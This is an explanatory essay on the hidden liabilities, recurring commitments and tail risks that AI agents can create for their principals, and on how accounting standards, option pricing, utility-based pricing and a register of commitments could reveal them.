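# Hidden liabilities, recurring commitments and tail risk left behind by AI agents

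## What a rise in asset value can leave out

An AI agent is a computer program that acts for someone else, for example by buying goods, signing contracts, renting servers or trading. The agent's principal is the person or firm whose money, accounts and legal standing it uses. Many agents run on a large language model (LLM). *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the simplest design as a loop in which the LLM repeatedly calls software tools based on the task and the results so far.

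Some agents of this sort already book flights and renew subscriptions within limits the principal set beforehand, without anyone reviewing each payment, according to Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*. The payment service in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) requires a security check for every purchase but, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, letting AI agents pay for purchases*, the company expects users eventually to delegate purchases within set spending limits, categories or time periods.

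A principal who delegates to an AI agent will want to know whether it has made money. The natural measure is mark-to-market value, which is recorded assets less recorded debts, at current prices. The International Accounting Standards Board's *IFRS 13 Fair Value Measurement* defines fair value as the price that a seller would receive for an asset, or that a debtor would pay to transfer a liability, in an orderly transaction on the day of measurement. The definition covers liabilities as well as assets, but it only provides a way to price items that another standard has already required a firm to record. Much of the problem with relying on mark-to-market value comes from which items are recorded in the first place.

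Researchers who test agents on simulated businesses use a similar but usually cruder measure. Backlund and Petersson had models run a vending machine and scored them on net worth: cash in hand, cash still in the machine, and unsold stock at its wholesale price. The successor test, as described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, has one headline score, the money balance after a simulated year. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gives the agent a software company with $1 million and grades it on cash on hand after 500 days. None of these scores includes payments the business has promised to make later.

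An agent running a simulated vending machine can make few commitments, and the machine's standing charge is only $2 a day, so the scores may be adequate inside the simulation. But *AutoVend* (2026), another benchmark of the same family, notes that a seller's decisions affect inventory and cash long after the seller makes them. A score taken on day 500 would not reflect a bill due on day 501. The problem is worse when the same measure is applied to a real firm, whose agent can sign contracts.

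### What an agent can leave behind

The simplest thing a rise in asset value can leave out is a commitment, a promise to make future payments that are already fixed or will recur until someone cancels. Subscriptions and minimum-term contracts are both commitments, but they differ in exit cost, the cost of ending a commitment or closing a position early. A plan that the principal can cancel tomorrow costs almost nothing to end, provided someone remembers that it exists, while a contract with a two-year minimum may cost as much to end as to keep.

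Ordinary purchases can have the same feature. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines an agent that plans a family holiday within a $5,000 budget and books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend. Every payment was within the agent's authority and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered, so a list of the payments would contain no errors.

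A contingent obligation is a payment the principal owes only if an uncertain event happens. Under a guarantee, the principal promises to pay another party's debt if that party does not. Under an indemnity, it promises to cover another party's losses. The most likely cost of such a promise is often zero, but its maximum exposure (the largest sum the principal could owe or lose on the item, however unlikely) may be the whole debt.

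Trading adds leverage, the size of a position divided by the principal's own money behind it. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) calculates leverage for perpetual futures, which are contracts that track an asset's price and have no expiry date, as the current price times the quantity held, divided by the trader's collateral. Exchanges typically cap leverage at between 10 and 100, depending on the asset. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) gives an example in which a trader posts $1,000 as collateral and takes a $10,000 position. A price fall of roughly 10% uses up the $1,000. If the price falls further, the trader owes the exchange money, so a position recorded as an asset has become a debt.

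Exchanges try to close such positions by force before that point, which limits the damage but does not remove it. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) reports that, in the fleets it covers, these forced closures made up about 3% of closed positions but accounted for 74% of the gross loss. This roughly fits the pattern of tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss. An observer who saw only the other 97% would have thought the results were better than they were.

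Concentration is different because it may involve no contract. The principal holds too much of one asset. Valuation at current prices handles this badly because it multiplies the unit price by the number of units, as though the holder could sell them all at that price. Under IFRS 13, a firm may not discount a holding for being too large for normal daily trading to absorb, or adjust the price for the transaction costs of selling. The reason is that fair value is meant to be a property of the asset, not of its holder. The valuation therefore leaves out the lower price and transaction costs the holder may face when selling.

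In the vending-machine run with the highest net worth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the strongest models, kept ordering new products when it could have restocked the machine from its own storage. The accumulated goods counted toward net worth at wholesale price. Of the ten runs by the two best models, only one ended with more cash than the initial $500, and it was a different run. Backlund and Petersson read the stockpiling as a sign of some mismanagement, which seems right, even though the run had the best result on net worth, their primary score.

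All of these items add to the principal's exposure, meaning what it could lose or have to pay because of existing positions and promises. This assumes that the agent's promises bind the principal, which is not certain. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) quotes the registration statement for Anthropic's share offering, which calls it "unclear" when an agent's actions create binding obligations for its user. The example that follows assumes that the agent's promises are binding.

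### A worked example

A firm has $100,000 in cash. Its agent makes three deals; the figures are inventions, chosen for illustration.

- (a) The agent signs a subscription at $500 a month with a 24-month minimum, and pays the first month. The firm needs the service for three months.
- (b) The agent guarantees a supplier's debt of $60,000 and collects a fee of $2,000. There is a 2% chance that the lender will call on the guarantee, and then the firm must pay the full $60,000.
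- (c) The agent puts $20,000 behind a $100,000 position in one asset, so the leverage is five. With 4% probability the position loses $48,000; otherwise it gains $2,000. The firm is liable for losses beyond its stake, so the bad outcome costs $28,000 more than the agent put in.

When the agent then reports, the firm has paid out $500 and taken in $2,000, and the position is worth the same as when the agent opened it. Recorded assets minus recorded debts come to $101,500. The report compares this total with a baseline, the firm as it stood before the agent began, and shows a gain of $1,500.

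Every number in the report is correct, but if both bad events happen, the firm loses $60,000 on the guarantee and $48,000 on the position. Those losses exceed its $101,500 by $6,500, and the firm still has 23 subscription payments to make, totaling $11,500.

### How the valuation misses the exposure

The statement includes the $2,000 fee in the cash balance but omits the guarantee that earned it, because it lists only cash and positions.

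Formal accounting is a good deal stricter than that, but it has a gap of the same kind. Under the IASB's *IAS 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets*, a firm records a liability of uncertain timing or amount only when it has a present obligation, can estimate the sum reliably, and is more likely than not to have to pay. An obligation that fails this test is a contingent liability. It goes in the notes to the accounts and not in the totals, and if the chance of payment is remote it need not appear in the notes either. A 2% chance is a long way below "more likely than not". (IAS 37 leaves many guarantees to another standard, IFRS 9, so a firm that followed the full rulebook could not necessarily treat deal (b) this way. The agent's report follows no rulebook.)

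For the subscription, the report counts only the first of 24 monthly payments, which is $500. On the day of the report, the supplier has not yet provided months two to 24, and the firm has not paid for them. Accountants call this an executory contract, because neither side has performed more of its obligations than the other. IASB rules leave such contracts out of financial statements unless they are onerous, because the statements describe the firm's position on a given date and not its possible position in the future. This is sensible enough for most contracts, since the firm will get something for each later payment.

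The subscription looks like a clear case of an onerous contract, which is one whose unavoidable costs exceed the benefits the firm expects from it. The firm has 23 monthly payments of $500 left but needs the service for only two more months, so the other 21 payments, $10,500 in total, buy nothing it wants. A careful accountant would record a loss, but only if they knew that the firm needed the service for just three months in all. That fact is in the agent's instructions, if it is written down anywhere. The $500 invoice doesn't show it, and looks the same as an invoice for a plan the firm could cancel tomorrow.

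Suppose someone does make an entry for everything that is uncertain. The obvious figure to enter is the expected value, which is the sum of each possible result multiplied by its probability. The guarantee has an expected cost of 2% of $60,000, or $1,200. Since the fee was $2,000, the deal appears to have earned $800. The position has a 96% chance of gaining $2,000 and a 4% chance of losing $48,000, so its expected value is $1,920 less $1,920, or zero. Both entries are correct as averages, but together they show a profit of $800 and leave out the possible loss of $108,000.

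An average works well when there are many similar items. IAS 37 prescribes expected value for large populations and illustrates it with a product warranty. If every item sold had a minor defect, repairs would cost 1 million; if every item had a major one, they would cost 4 million. The seller expects 75% of items to have no defect, 20% a minor one and 5% a major one, so the expected cost is 400,000. Because these percentages are shares of the goods sold, a seller of thousands of items will pay close to 400,000 if its estimates are sound. By contrast, the firm in the example has only one guarantee. It will pay either nothing or $60,000, never the expected value of $1,200. Under the standard, the most likely outcome may be the best estimate for a single obligation. For this guarantee that would be zero, but the accountant must also consider the other possible outcomes.

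The remaining gap arises because accountants value items one at a time, although the items can fail together. Under IFRS 13, accountants price each asset or liability by its "unit of account", which is often the single item. As an exception, a firm can value a group of financial assets and liabilities together if it manages them by their net exposure, has documented that strategy, and the items share substantially the same market risk. A supplier's guarantee and a trading position would be unlikely to qualify.

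But the bad events might well be connected. Suppose the supplier produces the asset in which the agent took the position. A collapse in the asset's price would then make the position fail and could ruin the supplier in the same week. The table compares the assumption that the bad events are independent with the assumption that the position always fails when the lender calls on the guarantee.

| Outcome | Firm's money before the remaining subscription payments | After those payments | Chance if independent | Chance if the guarantee never fails alone |
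|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither bad event | $103,500 | $92,000 | 94.08% | 96% |
| Guarantee only | $43,500 | $32,000 | 1.92% | 0% |
| Position only | $53,500 | $42,000 | 3.92% | 2% |
| Both | −$6,500 | −$18,000 | 0.08% | 2% |

The chance that both events happen rises by a factor of 25, from 1 in 1,250 to 1 in 50. The expected value is the same under either assumption ($100,300 before the remaining subscription payments), because the expected value of a sum depends only on the expected values of its parts. So an accountant who priced each deal correctly and added up the prices could not tell which of the two firms this is.

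Even in the first row, where neither bad event has happened, the firm ends with $92,000 after paying off the subscription. This is by far the most likely result, and it leaves the firm with $8,000 less than it started with, against a reported gain of $1,500. The firm gets only two more months of useful service for the remaining payments.

Whether the factor of 25 matters depends on what happens to a principal who runs out of money. In CEO-Bench, bankruptcy ends the run if cash falls below zero, and Chen and colleagues found that most of the models they tested struggled to finish without going bankrupt. Expected value alone can't show whether the factor matters to a principal who can be ruined, because it offsets losses in bad outcomes against gains in good ones, and a ruined principal can't stay in business to collect later gains.

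## First answer: put a price on every obligation

The most direct way to fix the agent's report is to price the guarantee and the remaining subscription payments too, and subtract them. On this view, hidden liabilities are ordinary liabilities that nobody has valued. Even an unlikely payment gets a small price.

Governments have made the same omission on a much larger scale. *Valuing and Accounting for Loan Guarantees* (Mody and Patro, 1996) describes budgets that recorded only cash. A direct loan of $1,000 counted as $1,000 of spending, while a guarantee of an identical loan counted as minus $10, because the only cash that moved was the fee the government collected. Much as the agent improved its report by collecting $2,000, a government could shrink its deficit by guaranteeing more debt and face the cost later. In the first half of the 1980s, Canada had about C$3 billion of unbudgeted spending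 from paying off guarantees and supporting borrowers who were close to default.

The United States changed its method in 1990, and most federal credit programs now have to estimate the cost of defaults and subsidies when they extend credit and enter it in the budget. Under this method, the loan and the guarantee in Mody and Patro's illustration both have a budget cost of $200, because the government bears the same risk in each.

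### Fixed payments

A fixed commitment costs the present value of its payments minus the value of what the principal gets for them. Present value is the sum of the future payments, each discounted for the interest the money could earn before the payment is due.

For the firm's subscription, this comes to $10,500, the amount due for months it doesn't need, if the two useful months are worth what they cost. Discounting at 0.5% a month would reduce this to about $9,850. Six more useful months would take off $3,000, so over two years interest matters much less than how long the firm can use the service.

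### A guarantee as a put option

The guarantee is harder to price, because nobody knows whether the firm will have to pay. *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees* (Merton, 1977) treated such a promise as a put option, which traders already knew how to price. The owner of a put may sell an asset at a fixed price, the exercise price, on or before a set date, whatever the asset is then worth.

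Let V be the value of the supplier's assets on the day its debt falls due, and F the sum it owes. If V is at least F, the supplier pays in full and the guarantor pays nothing. Otherwise, the lender takes the assets and the guarantor pays the shortfall, F − V. The seller of a put on the supplier's assets with an exercise price of F would pay the same amount in each case. For example, if the debt is 60 and the assets are worth 45 when it falls due, both would pay 15.

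The formula that Black and Scholes published in 1973 gives a price before the outcome is known. It originally priced a call, which is a right to buy. The price of a put follows from it, because the assets plus a put end up worth the same as F in cash plus a call: in both cases, the larger of V and F. For a debt due in one year, with zero interest and V now standing for the assets' value today, the result is:

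Cost of guarantee = F × N(−d₂) − V × N(−d₁)

where d₁ = [ln(V/F) + σ²/2] / σ and d₂ = d₁ − σ

Here σ is the volatility of the assets, meaning the standard deviation of their yearly return, and N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

With assets of 100, a debt of 60 and volatility of 40%, d₁ is 1.477 and d₂ is 1.077, so the guarantee costs 60 × 0.1407 − 100 × 0.0698, or about 1.5. At 80% volatility it costs about 9.4. Doubling the volatility multiplies the cost by more than six because the guarantor pays for the bad outcomes and gets nothing extra from the good ones.

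If the supplier in the example had $100,000 in assets, the formula would price the guarantee at about $1,460 with 40% volatility and $2,190 with 45%. The agent's $2,000 fee is between these prices, so a fairly small error in the volatility estimate could make a losing deal look profitable, or the reverse.

Real guarantees of the same size can differ in value far more than this. Mody and Patro report a 1983 calculation by Baldwin, Lessard and Mason for two firms, each with a guarantee on a $200 million loan. The guarantee was worth $166 million for International Harvester, which had heavy debts and a volatility of 40%, and $10 million for Dominion Textiles, which had lighter debts and a volatility of 20%.

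The formula rests on an argument that ordinary forecasts lack. Merton explains in his 1997 Nobel lecture (reprinted in *The Derivatives Sourcebook*, Lim, Lo and colleagues, 2006) that a trader who could trade the underlying asset continuously and without cost could copy the option's payoff exactly by constantly adjusting a mix of that asset and a riskless one. The option must then cost the same as the mix, or someone could make a riskless profit. Investors have to agree on the asset's volatility but not on its expected return, so nobody has to forecast whether the supplier will do well.

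### Renewals that nobody cancels

An automatic renewal is also an option, but the principal owns it. Each month the principal can pay for another month or cancel. If it always cancels in time, it never pays for a month it doesn't want. Otherwise the right to cancel is worth less, depending on how likely someone is to use it.

*Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses US card payments to ten popular services to estimate how often subscribers actively decide whether to keep a service. When a bank replaces a card, the subscriber typically has to enter the new details, and so has to decide whether to stay. Cancellations jumped in those months. In the paper's main model, subscribers made an active choice in 18% of ordinary months on average, ranging from 4% to 50% across the services. Sellers earned 87% more than they would have if the same subscribers had always been attentive.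 A second model, in which people are attentive but find canceling troublesome, also fits the data. Einav and colleagues think inattention is probably the larger cause, though they call the evidence circumstantial.

The firm can turn these rates into a price. Suppose it has a $500-a-month plan that it no longer needs and can cancel at any time, and that each month there is a fixed chance, a, that someone notices before the payment goes out. The expected number of wasted payments is (1 − a)/a. If a is 50%, that is one payment, or $500. If a is 18%, it is about 4.6 payments, or $2,300. If a is 4%, it is 24 payments, or $12,000, which is more than the $10,500 cost of the contract that the firm can't cancel.

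The card data exclude business cards, so a firm may do better or worse than this. The chance of cancelling may also fall with time. *Automatic Renewal Trials and Rationally Inattentive Customer* (Nguyen, 2025) models attention as decaying over a free trial. In the model, a longer trial earns the seller more from people who forget to cancel but makes the offer less attractive. If the only record of a trial is in the log of an agent that has finished its task, the chance that anyone cancels could be very low.

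### The example with every item priced

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Gain in the agent's report | +$1,500 |
| Remaining subscription payments, less useful service | −$10,500 |
| Guarantee (2% of $60,000) | −$1,200 |
| Trading position at market price | $0 |
| Result | −$10,200 |

The table leaves out interest and any extra charge for bearing risk. The trading position's value of zero already includes the firm's promise to cover losses beyond its stake. That promise costs 4% of $28,000, or $1,120, and without it the position would be worth $1,120.

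So the reported gain of $1,500 is actually a loss of $10,200. Nearly all of the difference comes from the subscription, the most ordinary of the three deals, which could not ruin the firm by itself. The two deals that could ruin it together account for only $1,200 of the difference.

### Promises without a market price

If the supplier is a private company, as it may well be, nobody can trade its assets, and the argument about copying the option's payoff doesn't apply as it stands. In the lecture that Lim and colleagues reprint, Merton addresses this by building a portfolio of traded assets that tracks the untraded one as closely as possible. The remaining error is uncorrelated with the return on any traded asset, so investors can diversify it away. In equilibrium they therefore earn no extra return for bearing it, and the same formula applies.

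The approach extends to new kinds of promise. The Kansas City Fed's *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance* applies it to stablecoins, crypto tokens meant to hold a fixed value. The paper found no earlier quantitative estimate of what insuring them would cost.

But to use Merton's method, someone still has to estimate the value and volatility of the supplier's assets. Mody and Patro point out that newer projects often lack the history the models need, and they want stringent tests of how much each estimate changes when its assumptions do. Canada's finance ministry used a cruder rule, making departments set aside 25% of the underlying loan for one-off guarantees, a figure Mody and Patro call somewhat arbitrary. For the guarantee in the example, that would be $15,000, against an expected cost of $1,200. An indemnity can be even harder to price, since it may have no fixed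 sum to serve as the exercise price and no asset whose volatility anyone could measure.

Giving a guarantee can also change the probability of default used to price it, because a lender with a guarantee has little reason to monitor the borrower. Mody and Patro cite the government-guaranteed railway loans of the late nineteenth century, where nobody monitored the borrowers and speculators diverted the money. A default rate of 2%, taken from loans without guarantees, might therefore be too low for a guaranteed loan. At 5%, the guarantee would cost $3,000 and the fee would no longer cover it. If the 2% came from the agent, the principal would also be judging the agent's deal by the agent's own number.

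### What the promise costs this principal

Even if all of the probabilities are right, Merton's formula gives only the price at which a well-diversified institution would take on the risk. In his example, a person with a family might be willing to pay far more than the actuarial cost of a life insurance policy, but doesn't have to, because competing insurers can pool many lives.

Unlike an insurer, the firm in the example has only one guarantee, so it can't spread the risk across many. If it can pay someone about $1,200 to take over the guarantee, $1,200 is a good measure of the burden. Otherwise it has to keep the risk, and a price that suits an insurer is too low for the firm.

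*The Cost of Capital for Alternative Investments* (Jurek and Stafford, 2013) found a large gap of this kind for investors in hedge funds. Hedge fund returns resemble those from selling puts on the stock market. A standard model implied that investors should require a return of about 3% a year, but the paper calculated 6.9% to 8.7% for an endowment with a large share of its money in hedge funds. The required return was higher because the holding was large and its losses cluster in bad markets.

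Defenders of complete valuation can reply that the price should then be the principal's own. This is usually measured by the certainty equivalent, the sure sum that the principal would accept in place of an uncertain result. Calculating it requires a utility function, which describes how much an amount of money matters to the holder, with each further dollar mattering less. *Utility Indifference Pricing* (Henderson and Hobson, 2004) applies the idea where the market doesn't fix a single price. The seller of a promise asks for the smallest payment that leaves its expected utility no lower than if it had not sold. A seller with no earlier exposure of this kind will want more than twice as much for twice the risk.

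One common choice, exponential utility, gives a short formula:

Certainty equivalent = −τ × ln E[exp(−x/τ)]

Here x is the change in the principal's wealth, E is expected value, and τ is the principal's risk tolerance in dollars. A principal with a τ of $50,000 would pay about $1,000 to avoid a coin toss that wins or loses $10,000, and one with a τ of $20,000 would pay about $2,400. The next table applies the formula to the whole example, first with independent bad events and then with a position that always fails when the lender calls on the guarantee.

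| Principal | Equivalent sure loss, independent events | Equivalent sure loss, linked events |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to risk | $10,200 | $10,200 |
| τ = $50,000 | $12,600 | $15,900 |
| τ = $20,000 | $20,900 | $43,200 |

The two cases have the same expected value but different certainty equivalents, and for a cautious principal the difference is more than $22,000. Insurers use a simpler version of this idea when they add a margin to their best estimate of the cost. *Approximate Solutions for Indifference Pricing Under General Utility Functions* (2010) discusses how the two methods are connected. In the last row of the table, the best estimate is $10,200 and the margin is either $10,700 or $33,000.

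Estimating the risk premium from the variance can understate it. Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, related this premium, the gap between the expected value and the certainty equivalent, to a measure of risk aversion for small risks. For such risks, the premium is roughly the variance divided by 2τ. For the cautious principal with linked events, this formula gives about $7,000 instead of $33,000, because variance gives too little weight to a rare loss larger than everything the firm owns.

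The full calculation needs facts about the principal that none of the three contracts contain, including its wealth. Exponential utility ignores wealth, so a firm with $10 million would get the same answers as a firm with $100,000. Henderson and Hobson recognize this as a strong assumption. The other common choice, power utility, accounts for wealth but can't handle negative wealth, and the firm in the example ends at −$18,000 if both bad events happen. Power utility therefore gives no price for that firm unless someone first decides what a debt it can't pay would mean to its owners.

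The price also depends on the principal's other exposures. A guarantee costs more to a firm that has already guaranteed another debt of the same supplier, and an agent that sees only its own deals can't know about guarantees made elsewhere. Changing τ from one fairly ordinary value to another moves the answer in the linked case from $15,900 to $43,200, yet Henderson and Hobson concede that users may be unable to specify their risk aversion. A principal that can't choose a value could look at expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst outcomes, which needs no utility function.

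## Second answer: record every obligation, priced or not

A firm can't price an obligation it doesn't know about, so accountants start by recording what the firm owes, to whom, and what would make it pay. They add a price if they can find a reliable one. The firm in the example has to learn that its agent gave a guarantee before it can argue over whether the guarantee costs $1,200 or $15,000.

An entry without a price is still useful. Suppose the list records the guarantee as $60,000 owed to the supplier's lender if the supplier defaults. Even without a probability, a reader can refuse to guarantee more of that supplier's debt, ask to see the supplier's accounts, or keep some cash in reserve. Accounting rules already require similar entries. Under the IASB's IAS 37, a firm that can't reliably estimate a liability must still describe it in the notes to its accounts, and must say so if it can't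 practicably estimate the financial effect. The US rules, which KPMG's *Contingencies, commitments and guarantees* (2025) explains, are similar.

But the same rules let firms leave out a good many obligations, including some that an agent could easily create.

### What IAS 37 leaves out

IAS 37 requires a firm to record a liability, called a provision, only when it has a present obligation that it can estimate and will more likely than not have to pay. A signed contract often creates a present obligation, but not if the firm can cancel it without paying compensation. A forgotten $500-a-month plan that the firm can cancel on those terms therefore creates no liability for future months.

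A firm can rarely avoid a provision by claiming that it can't estimate the sum, because the IASB expects firms to be able to do so in all but extremely rare cases. It can more easily avoid one on the grounds that the obligation fails the probability test.

Suppose deal (b) were an indemnity instead of a guarantee, and the firm promised to pay a customer $60,000 if a certain kind of data leak occurred. With a 2% chance of such a leak, the expected cost is $1,200. The firm records nothing, because 2% is far below 50%. It probably discloses nothing either, because remote items can stay out of the notes and most accountants would call 2% remote. IAS 37 gives no figure for "remote", but KPMG thinks US practice uses it for a likelihood of 10% or less.

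The probability test doesn't depend on the size of the possible payment. A 2% chance of paying $6 million fails the test, even though its expected cost is $120,000.

The test also gives odd results when there are many promises. A firm must judge similar obligations as a class, by asking whether it will probably have to pay on any of them. If the agent signs 34 of these indemnities and the leaks are independent, the chance that at least one will cost the firm money is 49.7%. With 35 it is 50.7%. So the 35th indemnity could raise the provision from zero to $42,000, the expected cost of all 35.

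Now suppose all 35 customers use the same software, and one flaw would cause every leak at once. The expected cost is still $42,000, but the chance of paying anything is only 2%, so the firm records no provision. These promises are more dangerous because the flaw would cost the firm $2.1 million. Applying a probability threshold to a whole class works well for product warranties, where faults are mostly separate, but badly for promises that fail together.

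### Contracts that cost more than they are worth

The subscription gets better treatment because it is an onerous contract. Under IAS 37, the unavoidable cost of such a contract is the lower of the cost of fulfilling it and any compensation or penalties for not fulfilling it.

For the subscription, the provision is the $10,500 due for unwanted months. If the contract lets the firm leave for a fee of $3,000, the provision falls to $3,000. This is true whether the firm leaves at once or first pays $1,000 for the two months it needs, as long as those months are worth what they cost and the fee doesn't change.

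A single clause is therefore worth $7,500 to the firm, and it doesn't appear on any invoice. The firm may have to give notice before a certain date to use the clause, and if it misses that date, it is liable for the full $10,500. An accountant can find the clause and any deadline in the contract, but not in the agent's list of payments.

### The American tests

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) sets the US rules for uncertain losses in Topic 450 of its accounting code (ASC 450), which sorts losses into probable, reasonably possible and remote. A firm records a probable loss if it can reasonably estimate the amount, discloses a reasonably possible one, and does neither for a remote one. IAS 37 uses similar terms, but KPMG warns that "probable" is a higher bar in the United States, nearer to what the IASB's standards call "highly probable". An obligation with a 55% chance of payment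 could therefore be recorded as a liability under IAS 37 but only disclosed in a note under US rules.

IAS 37 and ASC 450 can also lead a firm to record different amounts for the same loss. Suppose a customer sues over something the agent did. The firm will probably lose, and every amount between $10,000 and $50,000 is equally likely. Under IAS 37, the firm could record the midpoint, $30,000. Under ASC 450, it records the lowest amount, $10,000, because no amount in the range is a better estimate than the others, and it discloses the reasonably possible loss above that.

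ASC 450 also covers claims that nobody has made yet. If the agent has infringed a patent and the owner hasn't noticed, the firm first judges whether a claim is probable. If it isn't, the firm records and discloses nothing. This is reasonable in published accounts, where a note might prompt the claim, but the principal would surely want to know about the infringement.

ASC 440 covers fixed purchase contracts. It defines an unconditional purchase obligation as a duty to pay fixed or minimum amounts in the future for goods or services. A firm must disclose such a contract if it can't readily cancel it, if more than a year remains, and if the parties negotiated it as part of financing the facilities that will supply the goods or services. The subscription in the example meets the first two conditions, with 23 months left, but it almost certainly fails the third. An ordinary office subscription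 wouldn't qualify, however long its term, but a three-year reservation of computing capacity that helped a provider borrow for a new data center might. The buyer doesn't have to find out whether the seller used the contract to raise money.

### Guarantees have their own rules

Deal (b) is a guarantee of a debt, which both systems treat more strictly than an ordinary contingent liability. Financial guarantees fall under IFRS 9, the IASB's standard for financial instruments, rather than IAS 37. A firm that gives a guarantee records it at fair value on the first day, without waiting until payment becomes more likely than not. After that, it records the larger of an allowance for expected credit losses and the original amount less the income it has since recognized on the guarantee.

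The FASB reached a similar position in 2002, requiring a company to record a liability for the market value of the obligation when it issues a guarantee (*FASB Issues Guidance on Guarantees*, 2002). A committee of the American Institute of CPAs had complained that the proposal would create a liability for a transaction that might never happen, and that it didn't specify the matching entry on the other side of the books (Cheney, *FASB ED on guarantees is sure to guarantee questions*).

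For deal (b), the matching entry is the $2,000 in cash that the agent collected. If $2,000 was a fair price for the guarantee, the firm records $2,000 of cash and a $2,000 liability, and the guarantee adds nothing to the first day's profit. The agent's reported gain of $1,500 becomes a loss of $500, which is the first subscription payment. This change seems well worth making because it removes the immediate reward for selling promises. The agent could still report a profit later, as the firm earns the fee.

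The US rules for guarantees, ASC 460, have a wider scope than those in IFRS 9. KPMG lists indemnifications among the contracts they cover, with exceptions such as an indemnity for a firm's own future performance. PwC notes that the disclosures apply even when the chance of payment is remote. They include any right to recover the money from someone else and, if the firm can estimate it, how much of the maximum payment collateral would cover. So a US firm might have to record and disclose the 2% indemnity that ASC 450 alone would leave out, if the promise falls within the scope of ASC 460. An agent that agrees to a vendor's standard terms is unlikely to have checked whether it does.

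### The pending changes to IAS 37

The IASB is partway through amending IAS 37. Its November 2024 proposals cover three topics, according to Forvis Mazars' *Targeted improvement to IAS 37*: when a firm has a present obligation, which costs it counts in a provision, and what interest rate it uses to discount them. The "more likely than not" test isn't among them, so the amendments would not bring the 2% indemnity into the accounts.

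The proposals would make firms record some other costs sooner. A later note from the same accounting firm, *Targeted improvements to IAS 37*, gives the example of a tax on revenue that a company owes only if its revenue passes a threshold. The company now records a provision only once it passes the threshold, but under the proposals it would build up the provision gradually. According to RSM's *Documents issued during the quarter ended 31 March 2026* (2026), the board also tentatively decided to clarify how an obligation to transfer something differs from an obligation to exchange it. The distinction matters for subscriptions, where the firm gets a service for its money.

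The IASB was still working through the responses when it met on 18 November 2026. All 13 members tentatively agreed to go ahead with extra requirements for government levies and to keep the general rule that firms apply the changes retrospectively, with two exceptions.

### A wider map of obligations

Accounting standards determine which items belong in published accounts. A principal who wants to know what an agent has left behind needs to search more widely, and the economics of public debt offers a useful guide. *Contingent Government Liabilities* (Polackova 1998) classifies what governments may have to pay in two ways. A liability is direct if it will fall due in any event, and contingent if it depends on something that may not happen. It is explicit if it rests on a law or contract, and implicit if it rests on public expectations or political pressure. Polackova called this classification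 the fiscal risk matrix, and the World Bank uses a version of it in its guidance on managing public debt.

The same four boxes can hold an agent's deals:

| | Direct: the firm will have to pay | Contingent: the firm pays only if something happens |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit: a contract requires it** | Remaining subscription payments; a minimum-term server rental | The guarantee; an indemnity; losses beyond the stake in a trading position |
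| **Implicit: others expect it** | Upkeep of a system the agent built and customers now use | Refunds for customers the agent misled, even without a legal duty; rescue of a supplier the firm can't replace |

A search of contracts would find none of the liabilities in the bottom row. Polackova's example of a direct implicit liability is the running cost of a public investment. No law requires the government to maintain a new road, but everyone assumes it will. An agent that sets up a booking system for a firm's customers creates a similar cost. The firm could switch the system off at any time, but the business it would lose may be worth much more than the hosting bill.

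Polackova thought that contingent implicit liabilities often posed the greatest risk to governments, mainly because markets expect a rescue when banks fail. She cited Standard & Poor's estimates for 1997, which put the government's worst-case cost from the banking system at 10% to 20% of GDP in the United States and over 30% in Thailand, South Korea and Japan. The World Economic Forum's *Which countries are most likely to have hidden deficits?* (2016) describes a dataset of more than 200 episodes in 80 countries, from 1990 to 2014, in which governments' contingent liabilities turned into real costs.

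Implicit liabilities are probably a smaller share of the total for a firm than for a government, because a firm can usually refuse to rescue a supplier, and many will, while a government can hardly let its whole banking system collapse. Accountants still recognize some of a firm's implicit liabilities. Under IAS 37, a firm can have a constructive obligation if its past practice or a specific public statement has led others to validly expect that it will pay. An agent that refunds every late delivery for a year, without any policy requiring it, might create such an obligation for the next late delivery.

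Governments can meet a deficit target by giving guarantees instead of cash, so Polackova concluded that a run of balanced budgets doesn't prove a government has been prudent. Likewise, a high score doesn't prove that an agent graded on cash or net worth has been prudent.

### A register of commitments

Governments had usually documented each of their guarantees somewhere, but Polackova found that many had no single record that listed all the obligations and showed their total size. A firm with several agents could easily end up in the same position, with one contract in an email account, another in a vendor's web portal, and a third in the log of a finished task.

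The remedy is a register with one entry for each obligation. For the three deals in the example, it might look like this:

| Field | (a) Subscription | (b) Guarantee | (c) Trading position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterparty | The vendor | The supplier's lender | The exchange or broker |
| Amount per period | $500 a month | None | Any financing charge |
| End date | Month 24 | When the supplier has repaid the debt | None until someone closes it |
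| Renewal and notice dates | Last day to stop a renewal or use an exit clause | Any date when the supplier can extend the loan | None |
| Trigger | None; the payments are due anyway | The supplier defaults | A price fall; 20% uses up the stake |
| Maximum exposure | $11,500 | $60,000 | $48,000 in the example's bad outcome; up to $100,000 if the firm bought the asset and its price fell to zero |
| Exit cost | $11,500, or $3,000 with an exit clause | Whatever the lender or a new guarantor would charge | Trading costs and any loss to date |
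| Authority relied on | Instruction to obtain the service for three months | To be filled in | To be filled in |

The register contains no probabilities, but its maximum exposures show whether the firm could cover the worst case. Counting $48,000 for the trading position, they add up to $119,500. The firm has $101,500, so it would be $18,000 short if everything went wrong, which is the worst outcome in the worked example. Anyone could calculate this without a volatility estimate or a utility function. However, the sum doesn't show whether the chance of that outcome is 1 in 1,250 or 1 in 50. For a large firm with hundreds of entries, the total would be alarming even though the entries would almost certainly never all fall due at once.

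Adding a field for links between entries would help with that. If the supplier in (b) also produces the asset in (c), that fact should appear in both entries. IAS 37 sets a modest precedent by requiring a firm to show the connection when a provision and a contingent liability arise from the same circumstances.

The last row of the table needs the most care. An access log can show that the agent had valid credentials when it signed, but *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that current technical protocols can't establish the legal authority under which an agent acted, or whether anyone validly granted it. The register should therefore name the person who gave the instruction and the document that contains it. If nobody told the agent it could guarantee debts, the field stays empty, and the principal knows to look into that deal first. The guarantee may still legally bind the firm.

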